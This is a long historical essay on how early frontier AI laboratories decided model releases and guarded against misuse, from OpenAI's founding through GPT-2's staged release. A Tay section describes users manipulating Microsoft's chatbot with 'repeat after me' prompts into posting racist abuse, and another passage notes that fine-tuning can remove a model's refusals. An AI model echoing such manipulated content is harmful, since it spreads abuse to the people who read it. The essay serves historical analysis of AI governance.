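# How careful early frontier AI laboratories were about releasing models and preventing misuse

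## The laboratories, the models and the ways of releasing them

Early frontier AI laboratories were the few organisations that built the most capable general-purpose AI systems between 2015 and 2023. Their systems wrote text, drew pictures and produced computer code on request, and in principle a spammer or a propagandist could use them as easily as a student could. Each time a laboratory finished a system, it therefore had to decide who else could use it and on what terms. The main worry was misuse, which means a person deliberately using a system to cause harm, as distinct from the system making mistakes.

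No law set out how the laboratories should decide on releases, so they made their own rules as they went along. As late as February 2023, the field had no overarching standard for responsible release and no body to set one, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023). Irene Solaiman had co-written OpenAI's report on its much-disputed release of the text generator GPT-2, and later joined Hugging Face, which hosts models for download. Without a shared standard, whether the laboratories were careful depends a good deal on what one compares them with.

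### Which laboratories, and which years

Five organisations matter most. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. DeepMind was a London company that Google bought in 2014. Google also had large research groups of its own, as did Meta, which was called Facebook until 2021. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Microsoft built models too, but it matters here mainly as OpenAI's investor and partner.

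The word "frontier" came into use late, and one early definition dates from July 2023, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up an industry body. Their joint announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), defined frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones and can perform a wide variety of tasks. Taken literally, this definition excludes every model already in use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* now defines a frontier model more loosely, as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months. This definition can be applied tolerably well to earlier models, and GPT-2 met it in 2019. Groups such as EleutherAI, BigScience and Stability AI are not among the five laboratories, but they serve as a comparison throughout because they published models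 openly while the larger laboratories held theirs back.

The period begins on 11 December 2015, when OpenAI (2015) announced its founding. The founders promised to strongly encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and to share any patents with the world. They also wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society if built or used incorrectly, but did not explain how they would reconcile this risk with their promise of openness.

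The period ends in late 2023 with the first frontier safety frameworks, written policies in which a laboratory ties safeguards to specified dangerous capabilities. Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. By December 2025 twelve companies had such policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a survey that the AI evaluation organisation METR keeps up to date. These policies let outsiders judge a laboratory against its own detailed text, but there is mostly no such text for the earlier years.

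### Models, weights and fine-tuning

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. OpenAI trained GPT-2 "simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of internet text (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). It could also summarise, translate and answer questions to some extent, although nobody had trained it for those tasks. Misuse was hard to forecast partly because the maker of a general text predictor has no complete list of what it can do.

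The program contains a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. During training, a computer feeds in a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the word that actually came next, and shifts every number slightly to make that word more probable. The values learned after an enormous number of repetitions are called weights. The largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion of them and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion. At two bytes per weight, GPT-2 takes up about 3 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop, while GPT-3 takes up about 350 gigabytes and needed several of the best graphics processors of 2020 working together to run it.

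Anyone with a model's weights and enough hardware can run the model without its maker's involvement. They can also change it by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. A company can fine-tune a model to refuse certain requests, but someone with a copy of the weights can later fine-tune it to remove those refusals.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes model weights as both information, which people can copy and pass on, and a tool, which people can use. A developer can let others use the tool while keeping the information. Shevlane argued that sharing part of the information works badly by comparison, because no amount of know-how is enough for the good uses only. For example, the developers of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot, worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text.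 Users either could not run it or found a substitute for the missing code online and had the complete model.

### From withheld to open

Solaiman arranged the options along a gradient with six positions: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. The closer a release is to fully open, the less the maker can see, limit or take back.

At the closed end, outsiders get a paper or an announcement, or nothing. DeepMind took this approach with its language model Gopher, as did Google with its image generator Imagen. The maker keeps complete control because all use happens in-house, but nobody else can check its account. Solaiman noted that some image announcements showed only animals or human silhouettes, so readers could learn little about how a system handled people.

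A hosted model, or demo, runs on the maker's servers, and the public types requests into a web page. The maker can log each request, block some of them, limit how many each user sends and close the page. Meta withdrew the demo of Galactica, a language model for scientific text, within three days of launch. Closing the page stops further use through it but does not remove text that people have already copied.

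API access goes a step further by letting outside developers connect their own software to the model over the internet, still without receiving the weights. It gives the maker the most scope to set rules. Shevlane described how OpenAI sorted uses of GPT-3 into those it considered generally safe, such as pulling keywords from a passage, those it forbade, such as spam, and those it judged case by case, such as writing social media posts. The company could read the traffic, cut off a customer and change the rules later. But a customer's own users are harder for the maker to monitor, and a determined customer can train an imitation on the model's outputs. More important for judging the early laboratories, the ability to monitor use does not show that anyone did so. Showing that requires records of what staff looked for and whom they removed.

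Giving weights only to approved applicants is a middle course between API access and open publication. The maker chooses the recipients but cannot monitor what they do with the weights. A recipient can pass the file to a colleague or post it online, and the maker may never learn who did it. Solaiman judged such restrictions unreliable for anything downloadable, but acknowledged that they still create some barrier.

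With an open-weight release, anyone can download the model's weights. The maker cannot see how people use the model and cannot recall it. Some makers attached licences that prohibited harmful uses, but a licence is hard to enforce when the maker cannot observe the users. A fully open release also includes the training data and code. The benefit of giving up this control is that outside researchers can examine the model properly. They can do so only in part through an API, and not at all when the maker withholds the model.

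Staged release does not fit neatly on the gradient because it describes timing. In 2019 it meant publishing smaller versions of GPT-2 before larger ones, and people later used the phrase for any widening of access in steps. Pausing between stages gives a developer time to study what happens, but the developer controls only the stages still to come and can lose control of those too. Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion for a while before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them after twelve days.

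*Beyond Release* (2025) separates release (whether a component is available, and to whom) from access (whether people have the resources and skill to use it). A huge open-weight model that needs a rack of servers may reach fewer people than a free chat page whose maker keeps the weights private. The gradient is therefore not a scale from careful to careless.

### The custom of open publication

Machine learning had an unusually strong tradition of giving research away. In 2001 the editorial board of the field's leading journal resigned together to start a free one. When the publisher of *Nature* announced a subscription journal for the field in 2018, researchers pledged not to write, review or edit for it. Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018) reported that the pledge gained 2,160 signatures between a Saturday and the following Tuesday morning.

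Besides publishing papers, scientists frequently posted details of their models, or complete source code, on sites such as GitHub, according to *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019). *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019), by Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone, says they did so to spread the benefits of research across society and to let other scientists criticise the work and build on it. Conferences also encouraged researchers to share code. At NeurIPS, the field's premier meeting, the share of accepted papers with code attached rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019, after organisers told authors that they expected code but did not require it. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), by Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, reports these figures and also finds that authors from industry tended to withhold their code at submission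 and supply it only after a paper was accepted.

All this is easy to overstate, because code is different from a trained model. The best evidence on what researchers thought about models comes from *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed 524 people with papers at leading conferences. In the survey, 84% said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. Most thought sharing models should be encouraged but not required, and 59% agreed that institutions should review work for possible harm before publishing it.

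The survey's results call for caution because only 17% of those invited took part. It also ran in September and October 2019, in the middle of the GPT-2 release, so some answers may reflect the argument over that release as much as any settled custom.

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) pointed out in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that few researchers or laboratories always published fully runnable systems, and that their reasons for holding back were often practical or commercial. Companies had kept models to themselves before, but OpenAI's stated reason for withholding the full GPT-2 was unusual. It announced the model with some fanfare and then declined to publish it for fear that others would misuse it, which offended people who regarded openness as part of good science.

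### The main releases, 2019 to 2023

Release practices changed over time. OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 on 5 November 2019, nearly nine months after announcing the model on 14 February, and ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019) reported the release the same day. OpenAI opened its API on 11 June 2020. For models that Solaiman discussed, the table follows her account of their release. LLaMA, Claude and GPT-4 came out too late for her paper.

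| Date | Model and maker | Output | First form of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to November 2019 | GPT-2, OpenAI | Text | Staged: weights of four sizes, smallest first |
| June 2020 | GPT-3, OpenAI | Text | API for approved users |
| June 2021 | GPT-J, EleutherAI | Text | Fully open |
| August 2021 | Codex, OpenAI | Computer code | API for invited users |
| December 2021 | Gopher, DeepMind | Text | Withheld |
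| April 2022 | DALL·E 2, OpenAI | Images | Hosted for invited users; API seven months later |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B, Meta | Text | Weights on request |
| May 2022 | Imagen, Google | Images | Withheld |
| July 2022 | BLOOM, BigScience | Text | Fully open, with a licence restricting use |
| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion, Stability AI | Images | Hosted, then open weights after a leak |
| November 2022 | Galactica, Meta | Scientific text | Public demo, withdrawn within three days |
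| November 2022 | ChatGPT, OpenAI | Text | Hosted, open to the public |
| February 2023 | LLaMA, Meta | Text | Weights on request; leaked the next month |
| March 2023 | Claude, Anthropic | Text | Chat page and API, by application |
| March 2023 | GPT-4, OpenAI | Text | Paying ChatGPT users; API by waiting list |

Solaiman found that models were generally released openly until GPT-2's staged release, and that restrictions became more common afterwards, especially for large companies' most powerful models. Language models with fewer than six billion parameters mostly remained relatively open. She suggested that stronger models called for more safeguards and that more large companies could now afford to build such models and keep them closed. The date and form of a release do not show whether a company restricted a model out of caution or for commercial reasons.

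### Three yardsticks for "careful"

The most natural way to judge a laboratory is by the custom of the time, asking whether it tested, restricted or delayed more than its peers normally did. This is fair to people who had no established rules to follow. But custom can be lax, and it changes. Withholding the weights of a large model was provocative in 2019 and close to routine for a big company by 2022, so a laboratory deserves less credit for doing it later. Researchers also disagreed about the underlying duty. Solaiman cites a survey in which only about half of researchers in language processing thought that developers should bear ethical responsibility for later misuse of a system they had released.

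A more demanding standard is to judge a laboratory by what it could have known about the risk when it made its decision. This guards against hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome more foreseeable once it has happened. Some evidence was readily available to OpenAI, which was among the institutions behind *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues. That report, published a year before GPT-2, raised the idea of assessing risk before publication in especially sensitive technical areas. But a laboratory could know of a danger and still not know what to do about it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) explains that the same publication can help both people who want to misuse a technique and people who are trying to defend against it. By this standard, a laboratory could release a model and still have been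 careful, provided it had looked into the risk and had reasons for its decision.

The last yardstick is later rules, chiefly the frameworks of 2023 and after. They are convenient because they are far more specific than anything the early laboratories had, but nobody could have followed them in 2019. They do not necessarily make the early years look reckless. When Anthropic sorted systems by their potential for catastrophe, its example of the lowest level, which poses no meaningful catastrophic risk, was a language model from 2018. GPT-2 appeared in February 2019 and, judged for catastrophic risk alone, would probably have needed no special handling. The case for holding it back has to rest on smaller harms, such as spam and propaganda.

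## Promises, warnings and early incidents, 2014 to 2018

Before 2019 the laboratories had built little that a spammer or propagandist would have made much effort to get. The record of their caution in these years therefore consists mostly of promises: a review board, a policy of openness, a charter and a list of principles. There was also one public failure, when Microsoft released a chatbot and had to switch it off within a day.

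### DeepMind's ethics board

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, it agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to ensure that nobody abused the company's technology. Neither side announced the board. The public learned of it through a leak to the technology news site The Information, where Amir Efrati reported it in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (2014).

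DeepMind seems to have given up money for this promise. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, said that to the best of his knowledge Google's offer was not the best financially, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of the board. He added that he did not know the details of the negotiations.

It is much harder to find out what the board did. Tallinn's remarks come from The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, published in January 2017. The newspaper had asked about the board several times in three years and received one answer on the record. In January 2016 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said that the board had convened, that its discussions were confidential and that its main purpose so far was to educate its own members. DeepMind would not name them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the silence, arguing that a board concerned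 with the distant future should be set up well rather than quickly. That is a reasonable defence of the silence, but a board that was still learning about the subject is unlikely to have restrained anyone.

DeepMind chose to be open about some of its oversight. It named the members of a separate board for its health projects, who were unpaid and free to speak about what they saw. That board first met in June 2016 and planned to publish a statement every year. In October 2017 the company also opened a research unit on the social effects of AI. *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017) presented the unit as part of technologists' responsibility for the effects of their work. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017) pointed out that this unit was not the board Google had promised, whose membership was still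 unknown. The episode is decent evidence of what DeepMind's founders wanted in 2014, but it provides almost no evidence of how Google behaved afterwards.

### OpenAI's openness and the email of January 2016

DeepMind's attempt at oversight may also have helped create its main rival. *The Infinity Machine*, a biography of Hassabis, says that Elon Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman listened to DeepMind's plans at a gathering at SpaceX, then used what they heard to "double-cross" him by backing OpenAI. A LessWrong *Book review* quotes the passage and identifies the gathering as a meeting of DeepMind's safety board. This account clearly gives Hassabis's side, but the OpenAI founders' own emails also show rivalry with Google. The compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* opens with a May 2015 message in which Sam Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could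 not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

OpenAI's founding statement that December is usually remembered for its promise of openness, though the founders qualified it. They wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", a phrase that AFP's *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015) quoted. They did not say who would decide what was safe, or how. Musk went further and treated openness as a protection against misuse. In remarks reproduced in The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company*, he said the best defence was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group could hold an "AI superpower". This argument works only if defenders gain at least as much from a shared tool as attackers do.

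On 2 January 2016 Hassabis wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might increase the danger. He included a link to *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. The exchange, which came out in the lawsuit between Musk and Altman, appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026).

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised the essay for his colleagues. It concerned a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system's abilities increase too quickly for anyone to respond. The essay argued that if this can happen, and if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything makes it easier for an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build unsafe AI. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from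 AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup", with Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, copied in.

Within a month of promising openness, the founders had privately agreed that it would probably not last. The email is better evidence of their beliefs than the public statement, because Sutskever was not writing for an audience outside the company. OpenAI (2024) quoted the email in a post answering Musk's lawsuit, but ended the quotation in the main text just before the words about recruitment. Those words suggest that openness was partly a way of hiring people, and a company may drop a hiring tactic for reasons unrelated to safety. The danger Sutskever described was also very different from the spam and propaganda that OpenAI would worry about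 three years later.

### Tay

Microsoft faced actual abuse of a chatbot while the founders of OpenAI were discussing hypothetical abuse. On 23 March 2016 it launched Tay, a chatbot for people aged 18 to 24, on Twitter. Some users set out to make Tay post offensive messages, and its tweets came to include racist abuse and Holocaust denial. Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets by the time Microsoft suspended the account, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. BBC's *Tay* reported that Microsoft had switched the chatbot off within 24 hours.

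The attack seems to have needed no technical skill. According to PCWorld, many observers believed that users told Tay to "repeat after me", and that the chatbot repeated what they wrote next and added it to what it might say later. Microsoft never explained the method, so it is uncertain whether Tay kept these phrases for later use.

Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), two days after Tay's launch. He wrote that Microsoft had built filters, run user studies and tested Tay under a range of conditions, and that it already had a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, with some 40 million users in China. The company had prepared for many kinds of abuse, he said, but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Lee took responsibility and argued that developers cannot predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, so they have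 to improve such systems step by step with many people, often in public.

OpenAI later made much the same argument for iterative deployment, its name for releasing successive systems and learning from how people use them. Tay supports the argument less well than Lee suggested. Microsoft hardly needed a public launch to learn that strangers on Twitter would try to make a chatbot swear, and a few dozen hostile testers might well have found the problem beforehand. There is no published record of Microsoft's tests beyond Lee's description of them after the event. Madhumita Murgia of The Telegraph had predicted that the company would present the affair as a well-meaning experiment gone wrong, and Lee did describe Tay as a research effort.

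Tay ran only on Microsoft's own servers, so the company was able to switch it off. About a week later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing and had to take it down again.

### The warnings and principles of 2018

By early 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had given a serious public account of how people might misuse AI. It grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, and three of its 26 authors worked at OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. It looked about five years ahead and covered attacks on computers, physical attacks and political attacks, including automatically written propaganda aimed at the people most likely to believe it. While it was being written, people began using face-swapping software to make fake pornographic videos, or "deepfakes". Reddit and other sites cracked down, and its authors thought this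 had slowed the tool's spread, at least among less sophisticated users.

The report made four main recommendations:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers on malicious uses.
- Researchers should let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on, and should warn the people affected when they can foresee a harmful application.
- The field should borrow methods from areas with more experience of such problems, especially computer security. The clearest example was red-teaming, in which testers attack a system in order to find its weaknesses.
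- More kinds of people should join the discussion, including ethicists, security experts and the general public.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) was more tentative about restricting publication. Computer security researchers already kept quiet about serious flaws until someone could fix them, and the report asked whether AI researchers should sometimes delay or withhold results in the same way. It also suggested studying risk assessment before publication and "central access licensing", which is close to the API access that OpenAI offered for GPT-3 two years later. But it proposed these only as topics for research and committed nobody to them.

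They also warned that a company could abuse their advice by citing misuse as an excuse for becoming less open when its real motive was competition. They said anyone who became less open should give their reasons in public so that others could judge them. Their model was the debate in biology over gain-of-function research, in which scientists make organisms more dangerous in order to understand a threat.

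In April 2018, OpenAI published its Charter, which publicly stated part of what Sutskever had written privately. OpenAI expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. It first acted on this expectation in February 2019, when it withheld the full GPT-2. In the Charter, OpenAI also promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power.

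In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned", "safety-conscious" project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be the other project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Until such a project emerged, OpenAI argued, it had to stay at the leading edge of AI capabilities because advocacy alone would not be enough.

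Google published its AI Principles on 7 June 2018. Thousands of its employees had protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, responded with seven aims and a list of applications that Google would not pursue. The list included weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, and technologies likely to cause overall harm, although Google would go ahead with a risky technology if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Google also promised to work to limit harmful or abusive applications by outsiders, taking into account how easily someone could adapt a technology to a harmful purpose, but it gave no rule for deciding when to withhold a model.

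### What a promise can prove

A company can publish a promise it does not intend to keep. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how hard it is to send a signal without doing what the signal is supposed to indicate. One answer to this problem is the costly signal, an idea from the study of international relations, where governments also have reasons to lie about their intentions. A costly signal is a statement or action that will cause the sender a loss if it backs down. An insincere sender is less likely to accept that loss, so observers can learn something from the signal.

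*Decoding Intentions* (October 2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applied this idea to AI. It was a paper from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, and its comparison of OpenAI with Anthropic, which had delayed its Claude model, led to a quarrel on OpenAI's board, where Toner had a seat. The paper describes four kinds of cost:

- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment, which costs little unless the sender breaks it. The Charter and Google's principles belong here.
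- **Sunk costs** fall at the start and the sender cannot recover them. If Tallinn was right about the competing offers, DeepMind paid one when it accepted less money from Google.
- **Installment costs** continue into the future. A board that meets every quarter and reports every year, like the one for DeepMind's health work, imposes them.
- **Reducible costs** also fall at the start, but the sender can earn them back through what it does later. One of the paper's examples is investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret, which may eventually pay for itself in a better product.

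Most of the promises made between 2014 and 2018 were meant to bind the laboratories that made them. Such a promise works only if someone would notice a breach and penalize the laboratory for it. Self-interest gives a laboratory a reason to keep its promise only if the loss from being caught, multiplied by the probability of being caught, is greater than the gain from breaking it. None of these quantities can be measured for the early laboratories, but we can say roughly where each promise was weak.

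| Promise | Could outsiders see a breach? | What would a breach cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's ethics board for DeepMind, 2014 | Hardly, because its members and business were secret | Perhaps a dispute with DeepMind's founders |
| OpenAI's encouragement to publish, 2015 | Roughly, although OpenAI set no minimum | Reputation and recruits |
| OpenAI's promise to share patents, 2015 | Yes, because patents are public | Reputation |
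| OpenAI's forecast of less publishing, 2018 | There was nothing to breach | Nothing |
| OpenAI's promise to stop competing, 2018 | Only in part, because OpenAI would judge whether the conditions held | Reputation |
| Google's refusal to build weapons, 2018 | In part, mainly through its own staff | Protests and resignations |

The secret board fails on *p*, and the Charter's sentence about publishing fails on *c*. That sentence was a forecast, so OpenAI could not break it by publishing either more or less. If anything, it made later secrecy easier to defend, because OpenAI could reply to critics that it had warned them. It was still useful to readers as a statement of intent.

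The promise to stop competing has a different weakness. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI against them. It describes a "power shift" problem, in which a loss that looks large today may be trivial beside what the country making the promise could gain once it has the technology. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI, which would have to honour its promise when AGI was near and it had the most to gain from winning. Damage to its reputation might then seem too small a loss to stop it from breaking the promise.

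Patell and Guest also describe a "type shift" problem, in which the sender's aims or leaders change after it has made a sincere promise. There is some evidence of this at both Google and OpenAI. Google deleted its list of applications it would not pursue in February 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 gave the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, without the word "safely" that had appeared in earlier filings. These changes show how easily a company can revise a promise it wrote for itself, though they do not prove that either company's conduct changed.

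Google's ban on weapons was probably the strongest of these commitments when Google made it, because the employees who had protested over Maven were likely to hear of a breach and protest again. But the ban had little to do with releasing models, and no laboratory had made a promise about releases that was both easy to check and damaging to break.

The framework has limits. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments and that some signals are unintentional. A precaution's cost is also a poor guide to whether it works. A laboratory could spend heavily on a useless safeguard, while a cheap test with a few hostile users might have prevented Tay's failure.

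### Foresight or commercial secrecy

The more favourable of two common explanations for OpenAI's retreat from openness is that its founders saw early that publishing powerful systems could be dangerous and prepared to stop. The timing supports this. Sutskever wrote his email in January 2016, and by OpenAI's own chronology the founders realised only in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, and decided only late that year to create a for-profit company. They had therefore accepted the case for secrecy before they had much to sell. They also used the Charter to announce the change a year before they first acted on it, which they would not have needed to do if they had only wanted to protect their products.

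An unfavourable reading is that OpenAI used safety as a cover for ordinary business secrecy. In his lawsuit, Musk called OpenAI a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024), though his complaint is weakened by his having agreed in 2016 that OpenAI need not share its science. But OpenAI published its Charter only months after deciding to seek private capital, and the research it still promised to share, on safety, policy and standards, was the kind least useful to a competitor building a rival product. Both sides in the lawsuit chose which emails to publicise, so neither selection is a neutral record.

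The email partly supports the favourable account. OpenAI's founders had a safety argument for secrecy before they had an obvious commercial one, but it concerned a hard takeoff and cannot explain why they later held back any particular model. In 2018, both motives were also reasons to publish less. They lead to different behaviour only when a laboratory has something specific to withhold. A laboratory worried about misuse should look for evidence of it and relax its restrictions when it finds little, whereas one protecting a product has no reason to relax them while the product is still worth money.

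## The staged release of GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions. It released the larger ones over the next nine months, as it looked for misuse and found little. This is how a laboratory sincerely worried about misuse would act, but other groups were building copies of GPT-2 in the same months, so OpenAI also had less and less to gain from withholding it.

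### Why OpenAI held the model back

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation, gives the fullest account from inside the company. He conducted 42 interviews with people in AI research between 2019 and 2021. Some of them worked at OpenAI, including a senior member of the company whom he calls Cameron.

Cameron recalled that staff tried out GPT-2 during 2018, while it was still in development, and asked people whether "deep fakes for text" were a concern. Some told him not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, in an airport, he generated fake news stories about Theresa May and Brexit, and about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He posted them to colleagues and said which attempt had produced each one, so that they would not suspect him of picking the best of many. This made his colleagues much more worried.

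Cameron was frank about two other motives. Withholding the model was partly symbolic, because OpenAI wanted researchers to get used to holding work back before they built anything really dangerous. Staff were also watching Google, whose researchers had described a related design for language models in January 2019 and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting uses. Cameron expected Google to publish in the normal way and wanted OpenAI to shape the discussion first.

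OpenAI publicly warned that people might use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and produce spam and phishing messages, which trick people into handing over passwords or money. It also openly acknowledged the model's faults. Some of the text described fires burning under water, and even on familiar subjects such as Brexit only about half the samples were reasonable. That failure rate is a much bigger obstacle for a spammer who wants to send thousands of messages without checking them than for a propagandist who can read each article and discard the bad half. OpenAI published no measurements of either use in February, and its fear seems to have come mainly from staff trying the model and finding the results alarming.

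Shevlane points out that the reasoning behind staged release also affects which dangers a laboratory talks about. Delaying a model helps only if people cannot get the same ability elsewhere. GPT-2 was clearly better than published models at generating text, so OpenAI concentrated on the dangers of generated text. A government could also use a language model to sort through its citizens' messages, but Google had already published BERT, which was about as good for that. Withholding GPT-2 would have done little to prevent surveillance, and OpenAI left it off its list of dangers.

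### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI published a paper, the smallest model and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the larger models' weights, the training code and the dataset. The published material was still a considerable help to anyone who wanted to copy GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student who tried, told Shevlane that the released code was "basically 80% of what you need". OpenAI also asked people to use the model responsibly and to label text they made with it, but Shevlane knew of no attempt to enforce this.

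| 2019 | Weights published | What else OpenAI published | Reasons it gave for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Paper and code for generating text | Larger models could produce deceptive or abusive text at scale |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four models, a simple detector, part of the training data | Much less risky than the full model, and many others could already train something similar |
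| August | 774 million | A report and a template for partner agreements | Minimal evidence of misuse, useful applications, work with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a better detector | Text only slightly more credible than the previous model's, no strong evidence of misuse |

These are OpenAI's later counts. Its early posts gave 117 million, 345 million and 762 million parameters for the three smaller models.

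OpenAI did not announce this sequence in advance. In February it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and outsiders could reasonably have thought that it meant to withhold the full model permanently. It introduced the term "staged release" in May. By November it was referring to its "original staged release plan". Larger models were public by then, but OpenAI said it was completing the plan to provide a test case for other developers. If it had published such a plan in February, with dates or conditions, outsiders could have checked whether OpenAI followed it.

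OpenAI came closest to setting conditions for further releases in May, when it listed the factors it had considered. These included how easily different people could get coherent text out of each model, how much human help this took, and how soon others were likely to publish something similar. OpenAI had also considered the known uses of the model, the hidden uses experts suspected, the demand for beneficial uses, and the advice of outsiders. These factors were sensible, but OpenAI attached no threshold to any of them, so nobody could tell from the list when the next release was due. In August OpenAI planned to publish the full model within a few months, but warned that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change this, without specifying how much malicious use would be enough.

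Cameron told Shevlane that in April 2019 a colleague "successfully freaked me out" by pointing out that staff had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions about the larger models.

Shevlane interprets staged release as an attempt to avoid the Collingridge dilemma, in which people learn how a technology affects society only after it has spread too far to take back. Staged release works only if the way people use the small model is a good guide to how they would use the large one, which is questionable for GPT-2. OpenAI held back the larger models because their text was more coherent and so more useful for deception. A spammer who ignored the 355-million-parameter model because its text was poor might still have wanted the full one.

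### The partner agreements

OpenAI let four outside groups study the larger models before it published them. Cornell University tested whether people believed machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism explored how extremists could use GPT-2. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2. Some of their early results, particularly on how credible readers found the text, influenced the last two releases.

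*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's report on the staged release, summarised the agreement that partners signed. Partners could use the model free, but only for research OpenAI had approved. They could not share the model or use it commercially. They had to update OpenAI every four weeks and write a report at the end. They also had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and needed written approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. OpenAI's liability was "significantly limited", while the partners' was unlimited. Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice.

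This gave OpenAI much more control than it had over the models on its website. It could choose who had the weights, hear regularly what they were doing and take legal action if they leaked the weights. In some cases it gave partners only an interface for generating text, not the weights. The drawback was that OpenAI could veto research bearing on its own decisions. It could do so only on safety grounds, but its summary did not define safety.

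The agreements were also hard to scale in practice. Each took extensive negotiation, and only four groups had access while nearly everyone else who studied language models had to wait. Solaiman and colleagues suggested that the field find a way to vet researchers once and then give them access to several models.

OpenAI restricted researchers' access to GPT-2 to slow the model's spread, but in two cases the restriction helped to speed it up, because researchers who could not get the access they wanted built their own models. Rowan Zellers of the University of Washington told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered his group only the second- or third-largest model, through a demo, with no weights and no control over how the program chose each word. His group then built Grover, a similar model for generating fake news, and published its training code. The students at Brown University who eventually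 published a full-size copy of GPT-2 had also initially wanted to study the original.

### Watching for misuse

Solaiman and colleagues divided possible misusers into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier consisted of people with little of either, who might be acting out of ideology or curiosity. The report's example was the Twitter users who had made Microsoft's chatbot Tay abusive in 2016. The middle tier consisted of people who could program moderately well and might build a malicious product, such as a tool for posting spam. The top tier consisted of "advanced persistent threats", highly skilled and well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as those that work for governments.

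OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It reasoned that people in the lower two tiers often plan in public, so forum talk gives early warning of what someone may be building in private. Staff also consulted security experts and officials in defence and intelligence.

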